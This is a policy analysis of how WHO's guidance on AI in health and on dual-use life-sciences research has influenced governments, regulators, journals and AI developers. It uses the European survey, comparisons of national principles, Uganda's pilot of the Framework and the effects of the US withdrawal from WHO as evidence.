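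WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) appeared two months before ChatGPT. In the foreword, Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, took her examples from synthetic biology and neuroscience, but she also referred to "converging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI. The Framework has seven practice scenarios on subjects such as gene therapy, DNA synthesis and gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), and none is mainly about AI. The Framework also has no separate checklist for AI developers.

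This matters less for a laboratory than for an AI company. If scientists plan to use AI to design a protein, their institution can review the experiment's possible consequences much as before. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no experiment to review, and its model could assist thousands of projects the company knows nothing about.

WHO published a supplement to the Framework, *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research*, on 5 February 2026, but none of its seven answers mentions AI. WHO concedes in it that the pace of science "often surpasses the ability of regulatory frameworks to keep up", and recommends regular risk assessments, better training and closer collaboration. The answers are meant to help groups that the Framework had treated only briefly, including laboratory leaders, companies and young people. The answer on the private sector is about companies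 "operating in the life sciences domain", which would not obviously include the maker of a chatbot.

WHO could have dealt with AI as it did with biodefence, research into protection against biological attack. In its answer on biodefence, WHO admits that the Framework does not explicitly refer to the subject, but states that the Framework's tools apply equally to it. A similar sentence about AI developers would at least have made clear that they were included. They would still need more specific advice, because a checklist written for laboratories is unlikely to cover how a company should test a model.

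WHO is aware of the subject. *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, a WHO web page about a trial of the Framework in Uganda, opens with the convergence of biotechnology and AI. According to WHO, journal publishers who met at its invitation in 2025 also discussed AI as a difficulty in reviewing risky papers. WHO's advisory group on dual-use research is the natural body to advise on AI. The contents of its June 2024 meeting report (WHO, 2024) indicate that it has a working group on advances in science and technology. But the group's latest meeting report listed by WHO covers January 2025.

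The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in the same month as WHO's questions and answers. It reported that several companies had released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The experts were unsure how much practical obstacles still hinder novices. The report shows that developers were already making decisions about biological risk on which WHO's 2026 supplement gives them no advice, although it does not show that AI has made an attack likely.

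Biosecurity specialists have mostly sought advice on AI models from sources other than WHO. The Global Health Security Agenda is a partnership of governments and international organisations that works on epidemic preparedness. Its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) links to WHO's Framework, but for AI models it endorses proposals from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. These include an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop technical safeguards for models, and a "radically new, more agile approach" to national governance.

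NTI has since set up such a forum, the AIxBio Global Forum, and planned regular working-group meetings through 2025. It also worked with RAND, an American research institute, on an event at the 2025 AI Action Summit. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues report in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* that participants wanted AI developers and biosecurity specialists to share information without compromising privacy. They also discussed access controls, secure computing and audits. NTI was involved in all of these proposals, so they reflect one influential network's views more than a consensus of the field.

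In this arrangement, WHO would set standards for laboratories while a specialist forum worked on the models. This makes some sense because testing a model requires expertise and access that AI companies have and a health agency may lack. But NTI's forum lacks WHO's near-universal membership of governments, so poorer countries could have less say in it.

The division may also be hard to maintain. In NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of the forum's work in 2024, one participant noted arguments that the risks from AI would grow much larger with progress in neighbouring fields, such as laboratory automation and the screening of DNA orders. If so, safeguards on models and oversight of laboratories will have to develop together. WHO could make a modest start by adding an AI model to the Framework's existing scenario on DNA synthesis.

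## What governments, regulators and journals have done with the guidance

Advice that is partly out of date can still be influential if governments use it. The weakest form of use is for a ministry or scholar to cite WHO's text. A ministry goes further when it borrows content, for instance by copying a principle into a national guideline. The strongest form is for a parliament or regulator to turn the content into an enforceable duty. Citations are easy to find but are weak evidence of influence. Borrowing is hard to prove because many organisations have written similar principles, and a law that matches WHO's advice may have come from somewhere else.

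WHO also has figures on exposure to its guidance, which is weaker evidence of influence than citation. In *Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)*, Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for WHO, report that over 25,000 people in 178 countries accessed a training course on WHO's ethics guidance. On dual-use research, WHO India's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025) describes an online meeting in December 2024 that introduced the Framework to 66 laboratory scientists and other experts. Neither figure shows whether a hospital or laboratory changed anything.

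### The survey of European governments

The best data on national rules for health AI come from WHO's European office, whose region extends to Central Asia. It surveyed its 53 Member States, and 50 replied. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, which introduces a companion report on the EU countries, dates the data to between June 2024 and March 2025. The main results appeared in November 2025 in WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025):

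- Four countries (8%) had a national AI strategy for health, and seven more (14%) were preparing one.
- Forty-three (86%) named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adopting AI, and 39 (78%) named cost.
- Under 10% had liability standards, which determine who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.
- Thirty-two (64%) already used AI to help with diagnosis, and half had introduced chatbots for patients.
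- Twenty-six (52%) had chosen priority areas for AI, but only a quarter of countries had set aside money for them.

A patient in a country without such standards may still be able to sue under the ordinary law on negligence or defective products. But WHO (2026) warned in a policy brief on liability in the region that fault and causation may be hard to prove. According to UN News, nearly all governments thought clear liability rules would help them adopt AI.

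In July 2026 WHO brought 37 countries from all six of its regions together in Lisbon to discuss AI governance. Kluge (2026), WHO's regional director for Europe, warned in *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* that countries were using AI faster than they were learning to govern it. Almost 40% had no ethical guidance on AI in health, and fewer than half had assessed whether their laws were adequate. Only one in five taught health professionals about AI before they qualified.

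Kluge also repeated the 8% figure for national strategies. It matches the earlier survey, so it describes 2024–25 and excludes any strategy adopted in 2026. The EU's AI Act entered into force during the survey, in August 2024, but most of its duties were due later. Some governments may therefore have reported uncertainty about a law they had not yet seen in operation.

The survey measures national rules but not WHO's effect on them. Western Balkans Info Hub's *Artificial Intelligence for Health in the WHO European Region* lists the six themes in the country profiles: strategy, stakeholders and the workforce, law, health data, uses of AI, and barriers. Use of WHO's guidance is not among them. The four countries with a strategy could have written theirs without consulting WHO, and a country without one could still apply WHO's principles in its hospitals.

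The best place to look for WHO's influence would be the roughly 60% of countries that have ethical guidance. Researchers could compare those countries' guidance with WHO's, check which came first and ask the drafters which sources they used.

### National texts and the six principles

WHO published its six principles in June 2021. Singapore issued guidelines on health AI that October, and the Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's main medical research body, issued its own in March 2023. The table compares their principles with WHO's and with the seven that an EU expert group issued in 2019.

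| WHO (2021) | India (2023) | Singapore (2021) | EU expert group (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Patient-centricity | Human agency and oversight |
| Well-being and safety | Safety and risk minimisation; validity | Patient-centricity | Technical robustness and safety |
| Transparency and explainability | Trustworthiness | Transparency; explainability | Transparency |
| Responsibility and accountability | Accountability and liability | Responsibility | Accountability |
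| Inclusiveness and equity | Accessibility, equity and inclusiveness; non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | No separate principle | No separate principle | Societal and environmental well-being |
| No separate principle | Data privacy; data quality; collaboration | No separate principle | Privacy and data governance |

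India's list is close to WHO's, and the Indian drafters may well have borrowed from it, but the similarity doesn't prove that they did. India's three additional principles (privacy, data quality and collaboration) are also headings in WHO's document for regulators, which appeared seven months after the Indian guidelines. Both documents probably drew on ideas already in circulation. Muralidharan and colleagues note that WHO and ITU had run a working group on the regulation of health AI since 2019.

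The evidence that WHO's guidance influenced Singapore's is weaker. Singapore published its national guidelines only four months after WHO's, so it had probably started drafting them before WHO published. Their five principles also adapt a general AI framework that Singapore's data protection authority first issued in 2019. The guidelines are voluntary, and the binding rules come from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, which regulates medical AI as a type of medical device.

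The EU's AI Act is legally binding, unlike WHO's principles. It classes many AI medical devices as high-risk and requires risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements fit WHO's advice, but the European Commission proposed the Act two months before WHO published its principles, and the Act's preamble refers to the 2019 list of principles from the Commission's expert group. WHO has also borrowed from the EU. For example, it took the presumption of causation from a proposed EU directive.

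Medical device regulators also have guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national agencies align their rules. American, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for good machine learning practice in October 2021, and the IMDRF issued its own version in January 2025. These principles are easier for a regulator to apply than WHO's six. One is that developers keep training data separate from test data.

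Chinese law on informed consent also overlaps with WHO's principle of autonomy but has a separate history. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* traces a doctor's duty to inform patients to rules from 1994. Under the Civil Code of 2020, medical staff must explain a patient's condition and treatment, and must get explicit consent for surgery and for "special" examinations or treatments, such as experimental or risky ones. WHO would go further and include the use of machine learning in the consent process. A Chinese hospital that used AI to read a routine scan might not need explicit consent unless the scan counted as special.

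### Taiwan and the regulators' network

Liu (2025), in *A Study of the WHO Guidance on the Ethics and Governance*, argues that Taiwan's government has promoted medical AI without giving WHO's guidance enough weight. Taiwan had general guidelines on AI, but its health ministry had issued none for health care. Liu thinks this leaves companies and hospitals unsure of the rules and may cause trouble when Taiwanese products are sold abroad. Liu also points out that Taiwan has campaigned for about three decades to take part in WHO, and considers it inconsistent to seek a seat while neglecting the organisation's advice.

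Liu attributes Taiwan's lack of a health AI guideline to a belief in government, medicine and the technology industry that AI will flourish only if the state regulates it lightly. Liu replies that medicine has always needed stricter control than other industries, and that patients have to trust a product before they will use it. This is plausible, but Liu does not measure whether companies in Singapore or India faced less uncertainty after their governments published guidelines. Even without a health guideline, Taiwan still requires approval for AI software that counts as a medical device.

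HealthAI, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, runs a Global Regulatory Network whose members share early warnings about unsafe products and experience of how AI tools perform in practice. Britain's medicines and devices regulator joined in June 2025 as the first "pioneer" member. The network could make WHO's advice on monitoring more useful, because a regulator that learns of a fault found abroad can check the same product at home. But each member acts under its own national law, so joining does not show that a country has adopted WHO's principles.

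Governments have also begun to discuss common rules within WHO. The World Health Assembly's agenda in May 2026 included harmonising regulation for AI and health data, according to the World Health Professions Alliance's *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over ‘Data Sovereignty’* reports a disagreement at WHO's Executive Board that could slow harmonisation. Low- and middle-income countries warned that the rapid spread of AI could lead others to extract their data. They wanted strict governance and lasting finance, which voluntary principles do not provide.

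### Uganda's pilot of the Framework

The most detailed evidence on the dual-use guidance comes from Uganda, which volunteered to pilot the Framework after a regional workshop in Nairobi in January 2023. The prime minister's office coordinated the pilot with support from WHO and funding from Canada. WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use* (2024) describes the method and results.

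In October 2023 the organisers surveyed 36 organisations, including universities, government agencies, hospitals and drug companies. Eighty per cent were unfamiliar with the Framework, published a year earlier, and none described itself as very familiar with it. Over half reported a poor understanding of dual-use research, although two-thirds had more than ten years' research experience. Respondents knew more about ordinary biosafety and biosecurity, and most had received some training in managing biorisks.

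More surprisingly, 83% believed they were working on dual-use research. This could mean that risky work is common in Uganda, but it could equally mean that people who had just learned the term applied it very broadly. One definition in the questionnaire, research with "both beneficial and harmful applications", would cover much of ordinary microbiology. The organisers also chose the 36 organisations deliberately rather than at random, so the percentages may not hold for Ugandan laboratories in general.

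Three workshops, with 160 participants in total, followed between November 2023 and March 2024 and produced a plan for implementing the Framework. The science minister agreed that her ministry would lead the work and gave the national science council the technical role. Officials also proposed requiring scientists to complete WHO's training on dual-use research before their research protocols could be approved.

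At the end of the pilot, Uganda still had no law for monitoring dual-use research, and the money had covered only introducing the Framework and raising awareness of it. In 2024, ThePrint reported that the Framework was expected to be fully in operation by 2025. But in a later account of a workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention, Uganda's armed forces (the UPDF) described the country's Biosafety and Biosecurity Bill as still going through the legislative process.

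The pilot therefore produced a national plan with borrowed content but no legal force. WHO also reports that awareness of the risks rose significantly among those involved. This may be true, but the only survey it describes took place before the workshops. Sending the same questionnaire to the same 36 organisations again would be an easy way to check.

WHO has since built a self-assessment tool from the Framework, with one version for countries and another for institutions. Users answer questions step by step and receive a risk score and a list of priorities. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the tool's presentation at an event alongside talks on the Biological Weapons Convention in August 2026. If governments published their scores every few years, outsiders could see whether oversight was improving, though governments have a reason to rate themselves generously.

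### Oversight of dual-use research in other countries

Uganda's lack of rules is not unusual. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, published in *Science* three months after the Framework appeared, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) wrote that few countries had policies that fully managed the risks. Some had rules to prevent laboratory accidents but no oversight aimed at deliberate misuse. Pannu and colleagues praised the Framework as valuable guidance, which shows that influential specialists cited it but not that any government had used it.

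Canada and Germany organise oversight of dual-use research differently. Canada requires research institutions to have a dual-use policy that its public health agency has approved. In Germany, the national academy of sciences encouraged institutions to set up committees, and many did so although no law required it. Germany is good evidence that voluntary guidance can change what institutions do, but German scientists may take advice from their own academy more seriously than guidance from the WHO.

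Pannu and colleagues focused mainly on the United States and found large gaps in its policies. One of the two American policies applied to only 15 dangerous agents, and neither covered research without federal funding. They wanted independent reviews before research began, with their findings published, and hoped a better American system would inspire other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes a May 2024 federal policy on such research. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, so other governments have had no settled American model to follow.

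China put some oversight into law before the Framework was published. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* explains that the country set up a national committee on science and technology ethics in 2020, with subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI, and wrote the committee into legislation in 2021.

Countries could also apply the guidance through national ethics committees, which many already have. Magdalena Guraiib, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Oversight of Dual-Use Research*, searched WHO's database of these committees, looked at the committees' websites and contacted people for further documents. They found that committees had helped to guide policy or assess dual-use risks in only a limited number of countries. The method would miss a committee that gave its advice in private. A country may also leave the subject to a biosafety agency, so the research could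 be under review even where the ethics committee is inactive.

Committees would need help to take on this work. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes adding standard screening questions to the forms that scientists already submit for ethics and biosafety approval, and sending difficult cases to a national panel. Low-risk projects would get a quicker review so that committees could concentrate on the dangerous ones. The proposal is close in spirit to WHO's Framework and would cost less than creating a new agency.

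### Journals as a point of control

Journals can act even where a government has no rules, because most scientists want to publish. Pannu and colleagues suggested that publishers require proof that the relevant authorities had reviewed risky pathogen research, much as journals already do for research on human subjects. A scientist in a country without a review system would then have a reason to ask for one.

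The publishers and editors whom WHO brought together in September 2025 already had some procedures for dual-use research. WHO mentions author declarations, expert review and referral of worrying papers to more senior staff. But journals define dual-use research differently, so one may publish a paper that another would refuse. Authors can also publish by other routes, such as preprint servers, where a paper may appear before any editor has assessed the danger.

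Editors also face a conflict with normal scientific practice. Other researchers need the full methods, data and code to check a result, but the same details may help someone misuse it. Participants at the meeting concluded that publishers should assess risks in more similar ways, find more experts in new fields and manage sensitive data and code better. These are aims for further work and fall short of a common rule such as the one Pannu and colleagues proposed, under which a paper would not be published without a review.

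Editors see a manuscript only after the experiment is finished, so refusing to publish it can limit the spread of a dangerous method but cannot prevent a laboratory accident during the research. Journals are therefore more useful for encouraging early review than for replacing it.

### The American withdrawal from WHO

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. American companies and laboratories can still use the guidance, which is voluntary. But the American government no longer helps set WHO's priorities as a member, even though much AI development and biological research takes place in the United States.

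WHO also loses a partner in spreading the guidance. In June 2024, for example, the American health and agriculture departments hosted a meeting of an international working group on biosafety and biosecurity, where Ugandan officials presented their pilot. The loss may be smaller for medical AI, because the American device regulator can work with other countries through the IMDRF. That could make the IMDRF's principles more attractive than WHO's to companies that sell in the American market.

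The financial effect is clearer for WHO as a whole than for this work. The United States had been its largest donor, providing about $1.3 billion in 2022–23. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. It is unclear how much of the American money supported work on AI or dual-use research, but at least some of that work had other sponsors. Canada paid for the Uganda pilot, and the European Commission helped to fund the report on AI in EU countries.

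WHO has continued to publish since the withdrawal, including its 2026 texts on dual-use research and research ethics. Staff had probably begun some of this work before the cuts, so the full effect may not show for a few years. The cuts are likely to harm work within countries more than publishing, because training reviewers and inspectors across a country like Uganda costs far more than writing a checklist for them.
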